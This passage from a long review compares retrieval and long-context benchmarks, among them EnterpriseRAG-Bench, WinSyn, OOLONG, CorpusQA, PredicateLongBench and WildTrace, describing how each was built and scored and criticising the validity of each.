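The perfect results on missing information differ greatly from the fabrication rates that Roig found with RIKER. Most of the difference is probably due to the model, since GPT-5.4 also rarely made up answers when Lewis tested it on RIKER. The test is also easier for weak search systems, because a system that finds nothing useful is more likely to say that the information is missing, which is correct for these 20 questions. The evidence that the information is missing is also weaker than in RIKER. RIKER's program can determine which names it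 never used, whereas the model that wrote these questions had read only part of the archive when it decided that an answer was missing.

Vector search did worse than keyword search even on the semantic questions, which Sun and colleagues designed to favour vector search. They suggest that the models behind vector search are trained mainly on public text, which contains few internal project names and abbreviations. Shared wording may also have helped keyword search, because a model that writes a question from a document tends to reuse the document's words even when instructed not to. NoLiMa's measure of word overlap would show whether the semantic questions avoid the documents' words as intended.

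### How similar is the archive to a real company's?

Sun and colleagues compared the archive with some of Onyx's own documents and with BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of web pages on many subjects. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors **a** and **b**, the measure is

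cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each of 1,000 random documents, Sun and colleagues averaged its similarity to the ten documents most like it. They also used a program to sort each collection into ten clusters, then compared random pairs of documents within and across clusters.

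| Average similarity | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Onyx's documents | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Within a cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Between clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The nearest neighbours matter most for search because a system is likely to confuse them with the right document. At 0.83, they are as close in the simulated archive as in the real company, and much closer than on the web. A search system that works well on web pages may therefore struggle with either company's files.

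The match may be partly a coincidence of the collections' sizes. A document in a larger collection usually has closer neighbours, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested parts of their archive. They don't say how many Onyx documents they used, but they hope to repeat the comparison with larger real collections. If Onyx's collection is much smaller than half a million documents, its documents would be closer together than those in a simulated collection of the same size.

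Two documents from different subject clusters have an average similarity of 0.50 in the simulated archive and 0.36 in Onyx's real documents. The model seems to write about everything in a similar way, or to keep returning to the company's main business. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to the model's difficulty in inventing peripheral documents, which have little to do with anything else.

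They also expect a company's documents to fall into more distinct topics than web pages do, and say that their figures confirm this. The figures for Onyx, the real company, do support it, since similarity is 0.20 higher within clusters than between them, compared with 0.09 for the web pages. For EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the simulated company, the difference is 0.11, which by this measure is closer to the web pages than to Onyx.

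Sun and colleagues argue that the gap does little harm, because search systems easily discard peripheral documents. An archive without them would then be as hard to search as a larger real one. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Vector search relies on differences in meaning, so greater similarity between subjects could also weaken it and exaggerate the lead of keyword search. Onyx could check by running both methods on its own files and publishing only the scores.

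The comparison also includes only one real company, the authors' own, Onyx. Onyx and the fictional Redwood Inference are both AI software companies, so they are a close match, but the comparison is weak evidence about a hospital or a bank. Outsiders can't check the figures because Onyx's documents are private. Onyx also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. A chart by Sun and colleagues on the company's website ranks Onyx's product first with 72.4%, ahead of an agent called OpenClaw with 68.2%. The simulated documents, questions and marking program are public, so other researchers can at least check that result.

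### Gold answers that may be wrong

A question written from one document may have a better answer in another. In the depot example, someone writing a question from the email about Marl might list only that email as the source and overlook the minutes, which give the same cost. A careful reader would notice this among five documents, but nobody can read half a million. Sun and colleagues expect such oversights and call their gold answers "revisable hypotheses rather than fixed ground truth".

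To find missed documents, Sun and colleagues ran the keyword search, the vector search and the agent on every question and pooled the results with the original gold documents. In three runs, a language model then classified each document as necessary for an answer, relevant but unnecessary, or unhelpful. A new document became a gold document only if most of the runs classified it as necessary. They had generated more questions than they needed, so they dropped those that required corrections and drew the final 500 from the rest.

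If all three systems miss a relevant document, this method leaves it out of the gold set, and a better system that finds it may lose marks. Sun and colleagues therefore collect proposed corrections from users of the benchmark, since checking one proposed document is much easier than proving that no better document exists. They publish the corrections in later versions and score every system on the public leaderboard against the original answers, so that results remain comparable. A known mistake can therefore continue to affect scores until the next version.

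Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoverSynth* that incomplete gold sets make it hard to tell a system's mistakes from the benchmark's. They also found that across five collections, including some of Redwood Inference's wiki pages, existing question sets left 31% to 59% of the topic clusters untested. They were promoting their own method of generating questions, and they chose how to define the clusters. Still, low coverage is hard to avoid in an archive of this size. *BM25 Wins at Scale* counts 722 gold documents for all 500 questions, or about one in every 700 documents.

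### From 5,000 documents to half a million

Sun and colleagues also tested subsets of 5,000, 16,000, 50,000 and 160,000 documents, as well as the full archive of 511,962. As the archive grew, the nearest neighbours became more similar, and both keyword and vector search returned fewer of the gold documents in their top ten results.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* measured the decline in more detail, using 28 collections, each containing all the documents in the previous one. The smallest has 1,144 documents, including all the gold documents and 425 distractors chosen because they resemble the evidence without giving the right answer. Only the number of other company documents increases; the questions, evidence and distractors stay the same. This is a much cleaner test of the effect of size than RIKER, whose larger collections also require longer sums.

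The table shows the benchmark's main score when Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, writes the answers. The agent could call the model up to 80 times per question.

| Documents | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

As the collection grew from about 7,000 documents to the full archive, keyword search and vector search each lost about 20 points and the agent lost 39. The agent was slightly ahead in the smallest collection, though that difference could be due to chance, and 20 points behind keyword search at full size. A company with a large archive could therefore have chosen the wrong system if it had tested with only 1,000 documents.

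The agent's score declined partly because of a limit on its calls. It ran out of calls on 31% of the questions in the full archive, compared with less than 7% in collections of up to about 43,000 documents. But its score also fell on questions it finished within the limit. The agent explores one folder or search result at a time and can easily start in the wrong place, whereas keyword search ranks the whole archive at once.

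How far an agent trails keyword search depends on the agent. Sun and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-5.4, a stronger model, correctly answered 60.6% of the questions on the full archive, eight points below keyword search, but it included more of the required facts (61.1% compared with 56.0%). The two experiments used different scores, but both suggest that agents should start from a ranked search of the whole archive, as *BM25 Wins at Scale* recommends.

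Some methods were never run on the full archive. Several systems first have a language model read every document and build a graph of the people, products and events mentioned. One of them, LightRAG, could not finish when given 2,826 documents. *BM25 Wins at Scale* estimates that LightRAG would need about four years to process the full archive on a single machine, a problem that tests on small collections do not reveal.

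### WinSyn: answers before emails

EnterpriseRAG-Bench needs corrections largely because most of its questions came after the documents. Sutradhar and colleagues, who did the work at Microsoft Research, reversed the order. They considered creating simulated employees and letting them interact freely, but the conversations might have drifted, and nobody would have known the right answers in advance. WinSyn instead works down from a short story to individual emails:

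1. Start with a seed document of the kind a company might publish, such as a newsletter or a list of changes to a product, that tells the main events of a few months.
2. Invent a company around it, with 20 to 25 employees and their managers.
3. Divide the story into five to ten projects and record which of them depend on others.
4. Divide each project into tasks with dates, staff and expected results.
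5. Write a log for every task and working day, including who did what, what went wrong and who fixed it.
6. Write questions and gold answers from the logs, then lock the answers.
7. Write the emails from the logs. They may add detail, but they must not alter any answer.
8. Add distractors, and link each sentence of an answer to the log entries and emails that support it.

The daily logs are the ground truth. They are short and well organised, so a model can write an answer from the few relevant entries without searching the emails. The systems being tested are given only the emails.

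Once the answers are locked, every later email must avoid contradicting them. When the model writes about a task on a given day, it therefore also receives the answers to later questions about the same project and staff. The facts in Summary of a Haystack never change, but a WinSyn answer may describe the state of a project on a particular date, after several changes of plan.

In one example, an employee called Rina Patel asks on 28 July about the status of a project to recalculate some business figures. Emails from 22 July set out the full procedure, ending with a switch to the new figures. According to an email from 25 July, the team has drafted only the software's list of stages, and a colleague's reply adds rules that are still missing. A system that finds only the first emails may report that the switch is about to happen, while one that relies only on the latest message will miss the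 rules agreed at the start.

### Future leaks and other repairs

The seed document tells the whole story, including the end, which caused an error that Sutradhar and colleagues call a "future leak". A model describing the first month of a project would mention something that happened in the third. In a test, this could reveal a result too early or make an answer wrong for its date. WinSyn marks the passages in the seed document that describe events still in a project's future. The model may use them to understand where the work is going but must not mention them. A further check looks for leaks and repairs them.

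Other checks follow almost every step. Programs confirm that no task depends on itself through a chain of other tasks and that every task receives what it needs from an earlier one. Language models check for missing parts of the story, unsuitable staff and claims in the answers that the logs don't support. If a check fails, the model revises its work, up to a fixed number of times. Where possible, a separate model call does the checking, so that the call that wrote the text doesn't also approve it.

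This care required about 25,000 calls to a language model for four archives containing 601 emails and 100 questions, or roughly 42 calls per email. Sutradhar and colleagues say that the computation needed grows with roughly the square of the number of employees, projects and tasks, which makes much larger archives impractical. An archive of fewer than 200 emails would probably fit into a current model's context window, so a system might not need to search it.

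The checks could also miss a fact that is in the logs but not in any email, because they confirm only that the logs support each answer and that the emails don't contradict it. Every system would then lose marks for omitting that fact. WinSyn's links between answers and emails could reveal such cases, but the published scores don't use them. An oracle condition, in which systems receive only the supporting emails, would show how many of the facts can be recovered.

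### What the WinSyn scores mean

Sutradhar and colleagues tested two agents that search the emails in several rounds. Completeness and soundness (the absence of errors) each make up 30% of their main score. The other 40% depends on whether the answer is relevant, supported by the retrieved text and readable. With GPT-5.4, the two agents scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four archives.

These scores overstate the quality of the answers. Under the marking instructions, an answer of "I don't know" counts as having no errors and nothing irrelevant. If it also got full marks for support and readability, it would score 0.70 without telling the reader anything. Completeness, the share of the gold answer's points that a response includes, is a better measure.

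The table gives completeness for one of the agents, ReAct, with two models. The last column shows how much of the supporting evidence ReAct found with the second model, first without distractors and then with them.

| Archive | Emails | Completeness, GPT-5.4 | Completeness, Grok 4.1 Fast | Supporting emails found, Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe billing | 127 | 61% | 28% | 60% → 33% |
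| VS Code | 142 | 52% | 18% | 58% → 36% |
| Cloud platform | 151 | 67% | 33% | 81% → 60% |
| Data platform | 181 | 64% | 17% | 57% → 36% |

With GPT-5.4, the answers contained half to two thirds of the expected points, and few of their claims were wrong. They were less complete for daily briefings and project reports, which draw on many emails, than for narrower questions.

GPT-5.4 also marked these answers, and Sutradhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score its own work too highly. They repeated the test with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the agent and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, as the judge. Completeness was far lower, but because they changed both models at once, the drop could come from worse answers by Grok, stricter marking by Kimi, or both. The repeat shows that the questions are also hard for a model from another company, but it doesn't measure any bias in GPT-5.4's marking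 of its own answers.

The effect of distractors is easier to isolate, since the agent and the judge stay the same. Some distractors are routine messages, such as holiday notices. Others concern a different project with a similar name, or contain a mistake that a later email corrects. Adding distractors lowered the share of supporting emails found by between 21 and 27 percentage points, but reduced completeness by only two to five points, as it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

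### Do the facts change?

WinSyn differs from older simulated workplaces mainly in that its facts change over time. In *DRBench* (2025), each fact stays the same, so a system that has found the right file doesn't need to check another to confirm that the fact is still current. DRBench has 100 research tasks, such as finding out how a new regulation affects a company's plans, and the answers combine public web pages with the company's files. To make the files, a model outlines a document, inserts one relevant or misleading fact, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text, which makes the benchmark closer to a needle test in office documents than to a record of people at work. People then spot-check the files for contradictions.

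The HERB benchmark does include changes. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 chat messages, documents and other items. They wrote the question patterns by hand, then designed the work that would produce the evidence. In one case, a product manager shares a plan, revises it after colleagues comment in a chat, and revises it again after a meeting. A question about who reviewed the plan requires both the chat and the meeting transcript. Other questions ask which features the staff discussed but never built. Every item has a date, so a system can work out which version came last.

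This control requires people to design new questions and procedures for any other industry, whereas WinSyn needs only a new seed document. However, HERB includes 699 questions that have no answer in the archive, while WinSyn has none.

EnterpriseRAG-Bench lies between the two. A changed copy can make an older document out of date, but each conflict involves only two documents. Keyword search led to correct answers for 18 of the 20 questions about these conflicts. Choosing between the two versions seems fairly easy for GPT-5.4 once the system has both.

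HERB's results also suggest that finding the evidence is the harder part. The best agent that had to search the whole company averaged 33 out of 100. When Choubey and colleagues skipped the search and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash everything about the relevant product, it scored 77. This comparison makes the search look somewhat worse than it was, because choosing the right product had already ruled out the company's other 29 products.

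## OOLONG: counting across assembled text and real transcripts

In the simulated archives, the main difficulty was finding a few documents, and a strong model usually answered well once it had them. Questions about totals may instead require evidence from every passage in the text.

### Why a search cannot answer some questions

Suppose the delivery company from the depot example keeps its customers' messages in one long file, and a manager asks how many of them are complaints. Here are six messages:

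| Date | Customer | Message | Complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 17 | The driver left my parcel in the rain. | yes |
| 9 March | 42 | Can I change the delivery address? | no |
| 2 April | 17 | Three days late again. | yes |
| 20 May | 8 | Thank you, it came a day early. | no |
| 6 June | 42 | Is there a depot near Pell? | no |
| 11 June | 17 | The box was empty when I opened it. | yes |

The last column is the truth record, which is not given to the model. A search for "complaint" finds nothing, because no customer uses the word. Ranking the messages by meaning would help a little, but the system would still need a cutoff where the complaints stop, and finding that cutoff is the same as finding the answer. If the file has 3,000 messages and the search gives the model only the top 20, the model cannot count beyond 20. It has to read every message, classify it and keep a tally.

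The manager might also ask which customer complained most (customer 17), or whether complaints were more common before 1 June than after. There were more complaints before June, two compared with one, but they made up half of the messages in both periods (two of four and one of two).

### Assembling texts whose totals are known

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark around such questions, which they describe in *Oolong*. They made the synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, as follows:

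1. Take ten public collections of short texts that already have labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative and text messages marked as spam or not. Use eight for the test and two for development.
2. Have two models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every text, and discard any text that both get wrong.
3. Choose a random mix of labels and draw texts to match it, so that a model can't assume, for example, that half the reviews are positive.
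4. Give each text a random date and user number.
5. Join the texts until they fill about 95% of the intended length, then compute the answers from the labels, dates and user numbers.

The text lengths double from 1,000 tokens up to 4 million. Each length has 400 questions about 16 assembled texts, so one unusual text can affect 25 answers. Like the manager's questions, these cover counts, comparisons between users, and changes over time. The wording of some time questions also leaves it unclear whether the answer depends on number or share.

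All of this text is relevant to the task. One collection consists of questions such as "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?", which the model must sort into six types by the kind of answer they require. The questions average 39 tokens each, including the date and user number, so a 128,000-token text contains roughly 3,200 of them.

The filter in step 2 removed less than 1% of each collection. One discarded item was a football story about Wayne Rooney that someone had labelled as world news. But an item with a wrong label stays in the collection if either model assigns it the same label, and an error rate of 0.5% would mean 16 wrong labels in a text of 3,200 items.

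Most answers must match exactly, but a number earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|correct number − model's number|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by five scores 0.24. Because this rule ignores the size of the total, it penalizes the same percentage error more in longer texts. If the six question types were equally common, each would have about 33 items at 8,000 tokens and 533 at 128,000. A model that missed 3% of the items of one type would be off by one in the short text and by 16 in the long one, and its score would drop from 0.75 to 0.01. Part of any decline with length on these questions therefore comes from the scoring rule.

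### Gold answers from fans of a television show

The other half, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The players invent a story as they go, and dice rolls determine whether their characters' actions succeed. An episode usually lasts four to five hours, and its transcript is about 55,000 tokens long. The researchers used the 115 episodes of the first campaign and gave models one to 24 at a time, up to 1.3 million tokens.

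The gold answers come from CritRoleStats, a fan project that recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode. The researchers used these records to write questions such as how many times a character rolled the dice, or which spell came last in each episode.

A transcript is much harder to divide into items than a list of text messages. Players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it an hour later, or revise what happened. In one episode a player asks, "I have a spell called Disintegrate. Can I cast that on its wing?" The model has to read on to learn that she does cast it, and then count it only once.

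The fans compiled their records from the show, and the researchers describe no check that a reader could recover every roll from the transcript alone. If a player rolled without mentioning it, a model could get the total right only by luck. Testing people on the same text would have shown how serious this problem is.

Contamination is possible in both halves. The real transcripts and the fans' statistics are public, but models score too low to be reproducing the statistics from memory. In the synthetic half, a model may have been trained on a film review, but not on the total for a newly assembled mixture.

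### Do the two halves rank models alike?

Bertsch and colleagues tested nine models. The table gives scores at the shortest and longest lengths in their main comparison and the average across all its lengths, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 → 128,000 tokens | Synthetic average | Real, 55,000 → 175,000 tokens | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 → 46.4 | 70.8 (1) | 58.7 → 36.5 | 47.0 (2) |
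| GPT-5 mini | 85.1 → 40.9 | 63.7 (2) | 49.9 → 23.9 | 34.6 (5) |
| o3 | 86.8 → 37.5 | 62.4 (3) | 50.6 → 26.0 | 36.7 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 → 48.0 | 58.2 (4) | 50.6 → 26.7 | 36.8 (3) |
| o4-mini | 83.1 → 39.5 | 56.7 (5) | 41.7 → 17.9 | 27.1 (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 → 25.1 | 55.3 (6) | 60.1 → 47.9 | 53.0 (1) |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 → 39.3 | 50.7 (7) | 43.1 → 23.2 | 31.1 (7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 → 18.8 | 16.4 (8) | 2.5 → 1.6 | 2.1 (9) |
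| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 → 11.9 | 13.1 (9) | 47.9 → 20.8 | 32.0 (6) |

No model reached a score of 50 on the synthetic half at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on the real transcripts by six points in the scores Bertsch and colleagues report, although they name GPT-5 as the best model on both halves.

The two rankings agree only moderately. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.53. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the correlation among the other seven models is 0.82.

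Both exceptions have a known cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest synthetic score at 8,000 tokens, but on longer texts it more often reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. Google's service then returns nothing, which scores zero, while a truncated answer from another model may earn some credit. A filter against reproducing web text also blocked some answers, because the film reviews are all over the internet. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label the items one by one and ran out of room. About 60% of its responses contained no answer, and its average was worse than random guessing. Neither problem appeared on the transcripts. The synthetic ranking therefore depends partly on how each model and its software handle very long answers, which matters to users but is a different ability from reading.

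### Labelling or counting?

A wrong total could come from misjudging the items or from losing track of them. To find out which, Bertsch and colleagues reran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the synthetic half with the correct label written beside every text. For most questions, the models only had to pick out the relevant items and count them.

Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points when the models were given the labels used to mark their answers. Even the largest gain would leave GPT-5 below 60 at 128,000 tokens, so most of the difficulty lies in identifying and combining the items. The gains were not consistently larger in longer texts, which they would have been if labelling mistakes accumulated, and the weaker model did not gain more than the stronger one. The experiment also removes most of the concern about wrong labels in the truth record, because the models and the marker used the same labels.

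The result holds for texts that the researchers chose because they were easy to label. With harder items, such as borderline insurance claims, labelling could well be the main problem. The same experiment can't be run on the transcripts, so the cause of the low scores there remains unknown.

Tallying thousands of items is hard partly because a model has limited room to write out the count. When Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5 nano reason at greater length, it did better on short texts, but beyond 64,000 tokens the extra reasoning made little difference. Questions about time were the hardest of the three kinds. They require a model to sort the items by date as well as by label, and the ambiguous wording may also have lowered scores.

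### Scores from 2026

Newer models still get worse as the text grows. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on new OOLONG-synth questions and on RULER, a suite of mostly needle tasks. The model's OOLONG score fell from 71.8 at 10,000 tokens to 47.9 at 320,000, while its RULER score stayed between 93 and 95. Each length had only 30 OOLONG questions, so individual scores are imprecise, but the decline continues across most of the six lengths.

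In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 OOLONG-synth questions with texts of about 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when it read the text directly, compared with 48% for the best model of 2025 at that length. With mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model run commands on files, it scored 86% at less than a third of the cost. Three other agent systems scored between 70% and 78%. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5, from 59% with the full text to 72% as a coding agent, on 199 questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens.

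These gains depend on the text being assembled from items that stand alone, which lets an agent label them in small batches and have a program add up the results. Sandlund trained a small open model to do something similar, passing pieces of the text to copies of itself that each handled at most 8,000 tokens. At 320,000 tokens it scored 47.0, about the same as GPT-5.4. Pham and colleagues also wrote four tasks in which one finding often determines what to look for next. Every agent system improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on some of these tasks and worsened them on others.

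Bertsch and colleagues foresaw the shortcut and defend the test on the grounds that people often upload a large file and ask their question without splitting it up first. But all of these 2026 scores come from the synthetic half, and an agent that reaches 86% there may do much worse on a five-hour conversation with no clean boundaries between items.

### CorpusQA: from real reports to a database

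*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes totals over real documents by reversing RIKER's method. It starts with financial, university and property documents and extracts a database from them. For some collections, three language models read each document several times and look for chosen figures, such as a company's revenue. The method accepts a figure only if a clear majority of the readings agree, and drops any document without agreement on every figure. The other collections already come with structured data.

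The figures go into one table, with a row for each company or university. One question might be which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. A language model translates the question into a database query, and a program runs the query to get the gold answer. The tested systems receive only the documents, in sets of nominally 128,000 to 10 million tokens, with 329 questions for each size.

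Lu and colleagues describe the answers as 100% accurate. The extracted figures are well supported. People checked 1,000 records from each of two collections and agreed with 94% of the records from one and 99% from the other, and a second review found that the models had been right in every disputed case. But the researchers report no similar check on the translation of questions into database queries, where a mistake could produce a precise answer to a different question.

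The table compares three ways of using Gemini 2.5 Pro by the percentage of correct answers. The model read all the documents directly, received passages from a search (RAG), or worked as a "memory agent", which reads the documents piece by piece and updates a fixed-size set of notes as it goes.

| Method | 128,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 80.2 | 50.7 | too long | too long |
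| Memory agent | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Retrieval (RAG) | 55.9 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that memory-based systems are more promising than ever larger context windows. Their scores support this only for collections too large for any context window, since direct reading did better at both lengths where it was possible. RAG failed at the largest sizes partly because the search passed on too few passages. At 10 million tokens, it passed on fewer passages than there were documents, so the model could not have seen a figure from each document.

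Longer sets also contain more documents. The same was true in RIKER, where it was one reason accuracy on aggregation questions fell. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens, so an average set at the shortest length can hold only about nine documents, compared with up to 88 at the next length.

CorpusQA questions require information from every document, but from nowhere near every sentence. At 128,000 tokens, a human expert answered 9 of 12 questions correctly and took about 18 minutes on each, although reading that much text would take most of a day. Presumably the expert went straight to the relevant tables. At 4 million tokens, the expert ran out of time or gave up on all 12.

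More recent scores are higher. In its published results for V4 Pro, DeepSeek lists 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the million-token questions, 62.0% for V4 Pro and 53.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 on a retrieval test of the same length, in which a model must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation.

### PredicateLongBench: random strings and natural words

OOLONG's two halves differ in their questions as well as their text, so a gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of natural text. PredicateLongBench, from Jain and Velingker, comes closer to a matched pair. Its synthetic version is the list of random strings with one planted run in alphabetical order. Its natural version uses the words of a real document, such as a novel or a legal text, in their original order. The target there is the longest alphabetical run the document happens to contain, which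 is six to ten words long.

These are the percentages of correct answers for three models reasoning at high effort, with random strings first and natural words second:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a run of a given length | 97 / 61 | 62 / 36 | 43 / 6 |
| The same, with scattered decoys | 1 / 49 | 0 / 36 | 2 / 11 |
| The same, with decoys near the target | 98 / 93 | 70 / 68 | 64 / 56 |
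| Find the longest run | 23 / 20 | 12 / 7 | 2 / 0 |

The question in the last row depends on the whole input. The list and the correct answer are the same as in the first row, but the model is no longer told how long the run is, so after finding one it must check the rest of the list for a longer one. Accuracy fell steeply with both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 did much better when it could use more than about 16,000 output tokens, though still worse than on the first task.

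Natural words look harder in the first row, but their lists are also longer, at up to 365,000 tokens compared with about 128,000 for the random strings, and so are their targets. The gap shrank to between two and eight points when a cluster of decoys marked the right area. Natural words therefore seem to add little difficulty when the model has a cue to the target's location.

Scattered decoys had the opposite effect, ruining performance on random strings but doing little harm to the two strongest models on natural text. Jain and Velingker suggest that natural words give models a signal that random strings lack. That signal may well be grammar, because the target is part of a real passage, while the decoys are words drawn at random from the document's vocabulary. The decoys may therefore stand out from the text, as the needle stood out from the essays in Kamradt's test.

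The collapse on random strings is odd. Each decoy is five words that are one swap away from sorted order, as are ten of the 120 possible orders of five words. A random list of 26,000 words should therefore already contain about 2,000 such near-misses, so adding eight more should make hardly any difference.

A shortcut in the original task may explain the results. In the published procedure, the program copies the target's words from the list and inserts them at a new place, leaving the originals in. If the actual code does the same, those words occur twice and almost all others once, so a model could find the target by looking for repeated words. Decoys made the same way would hide that cue when scattered, but not when placed beside the target. The results would then be weaker evidence that scattering makes a search hard. Rerunning the test without repeated words would show whether this explanation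 is right.

A closer pairing would start from the natural list and replace each distinct word with its own random string, keeping the alphabetical order the same. This would remove the language but preserve the runs, the repetitions and the number of words. The strings would have to take up about as many tokens as the words they replace, since Jain and Velingker's results show that the number of words per token can matter a lot.

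## WildTrace: questions built on evidence already in real documents

The decoys in PredicateLongBench may have been detectable because they were added to a finished text. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in WildTrace, a benchmark from July 2026, by using only evidence already in the documents. Its 481 questions concern 214 long documents: English accident reports, English fiction and some Chinese literature.

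### The case against planted facts

Chen and colleagues object to tests built on single planted facts or sets of them, and to multi-step questions whose makers chose the steps first and then arranged text to fit. Planted evidence may stand out by its wording, style or position, or be packed more or less densely than evidence in a real document. A model can use any of these cues instead of following the reasoning in the document.

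Real documents spread out their evidence because of how they are organized or how they tell a story. An accident report may describe the operating conditions, the design flaw and the missed safety check dozens of sections apart because each belongs under a different heading. A novel may not reveal a character's motive until long after the act it explains.

The objection applies more to Kamradt's sandwich sentence than to the rents in RIKER, which appear where a lease would normally state them. Chen and colleagues also support it only by argument, since they did not compare planted and natural versions of the same question.

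### From an accident report to a question

The usual way to write a question about a long document is to think of one and then look for passages that answer it, which favours convenient passages. Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction:

1. Cut the document into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens.
2. Have a language model list the people, events, dates and relations in each window, with a quotation or an exact position for each.
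3. Link facts from different windows if the text supports the link, for example because one event caused another. Simple rules propose the obvious links, and a model proposes those that depend on paraphrase or implication.
4. Search the resulting network for useful patterns, such as several causes that lead to one outcome.
5. Write the question, the reference answer and a rubric, a marking scheme in which each point corresponds to a fact or link in the evidence.

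One published question concerns a pipeline that ruptured after corrosion had thinned its wall. It asks what condition inside a drip (a trap for liquids) made liquid collect where the pipe later burst, and what feature of a nearby valve kept cleaning devices from removing the liquid. Both facts are needed to explain the accident, because the liquid had to collect there and remain.

WildTrace has seven kinds of question, with 65 to 73 of each. The last column gives the average score of the 18 systems that Chen and colleagues tested.

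| Kind | Example from the published questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection (several clues point to one answer) | Who plays the violin, is a pale boy of fifteen and has a printing press? | 70 |
| Comparison | How did a chemical plant's response to a leak in 2009 differ from its response to one in 2010? | 61 |
| Forward chain | What made liquid collect in the pipeline, and what stopped its removal? | 53–54 |
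| Order of events | What happened to Hugh's sword, from when he got it to when he gave it up? | 53–54 |
| Several causes | Which independent factors wore out a part of an aircraft's tail? | 53–54 |
| Best explanation | Why did a man believe he had seen a ghost steal a horse? | 53–54 |
| Counterfactual | What would have been different if Isabella had not encouraged Captain Tilney in public? | 49 |

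### Asking without the document, or without one clue

A model can sometimes answer a question about a real document by a shortcut that the question's writer did not intend. Chen and colleagues ran nine checks, of which three matter most.

The first check removes questions that models can answer from memory. WildTrace gave each question to strong models without the document and rejected it if a model could give the core of the answer. This removed about 1,300 of the 3,506 candidate questions (38%).

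The second check blocks questions that only seem to need several clues. The researchers removed each clue in turn and checked that the remaining ones no longer settled the answer. They also tested each clue's window on its own and rejected the question if that window was enough. This check is especially important for accident reports, which often repeat their findings in a summary. If one paragraph of the pipeline report explained both the drip and the valve, a model could copy it and ignore the rest.

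The third check is an oracle condition, in which strong models received only the windows with the clues and had to recover the core of the answer. If they couldn't, the question was unclear or the evidence incomplete. Every remaining question passed, so failures on the full document should come mostly from difficulty finding the evidence in a long text or keeping it apart from similar material. Chen and colleagues used this condition only to select questions and published no scores for it, so readers can't tell how much each model's score drops on the full document.

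After these checks, people reviewed the passages, answers and rubrics. In the end 481 questions remained, or 13.7% of the candidates.

Some questions that passed the second check seem like they should have failed it. One asks who has a sister named Clara, four years younger, and owns an embroidered marker she made for him. Either detail alone is enough to identify the person. The question may have passed because a window of first-person narration doesn't always include the narrator's name, but a model with the whole novel can easily find it.

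Prior knowledge of the fiction is also harder for the first check to rule out than the description "lesser-known" suggests. The published questions mention characters and places from *Northanger Abbey*, *The Phantom of the Opera*, *The House of the Seven Gables* and the Sherlock Holmes stories. (*Northanger Abbey* seems to be in the collection twice, in files of almost the same length.) A model that can't give the answer from memory may still have memorized enough of the plot to find the right chapter, and newer models may have memorized more than those used for the check.

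### The scores of 18 systems

Three language models marked every answer against the rubric, and the score is the average share of points awarded. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6%, GPT-5.5 with 71.0% and GLM-5.2 with 70.9%. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so their order could be due to chance.

Longer documents had a surprisingly limited effect on the best models. The top six averaged about 85% on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They averaged 70% in the next group, up to 181,000 tokens, and 71% on the longest documents, from 724,000 to a million tokens. Chen and colleagues describe a graded decline, but these six models' scores look more like one drop followed by an uneven plateau. Each length group has different documents and questions, so even that drop may have causes other than length.

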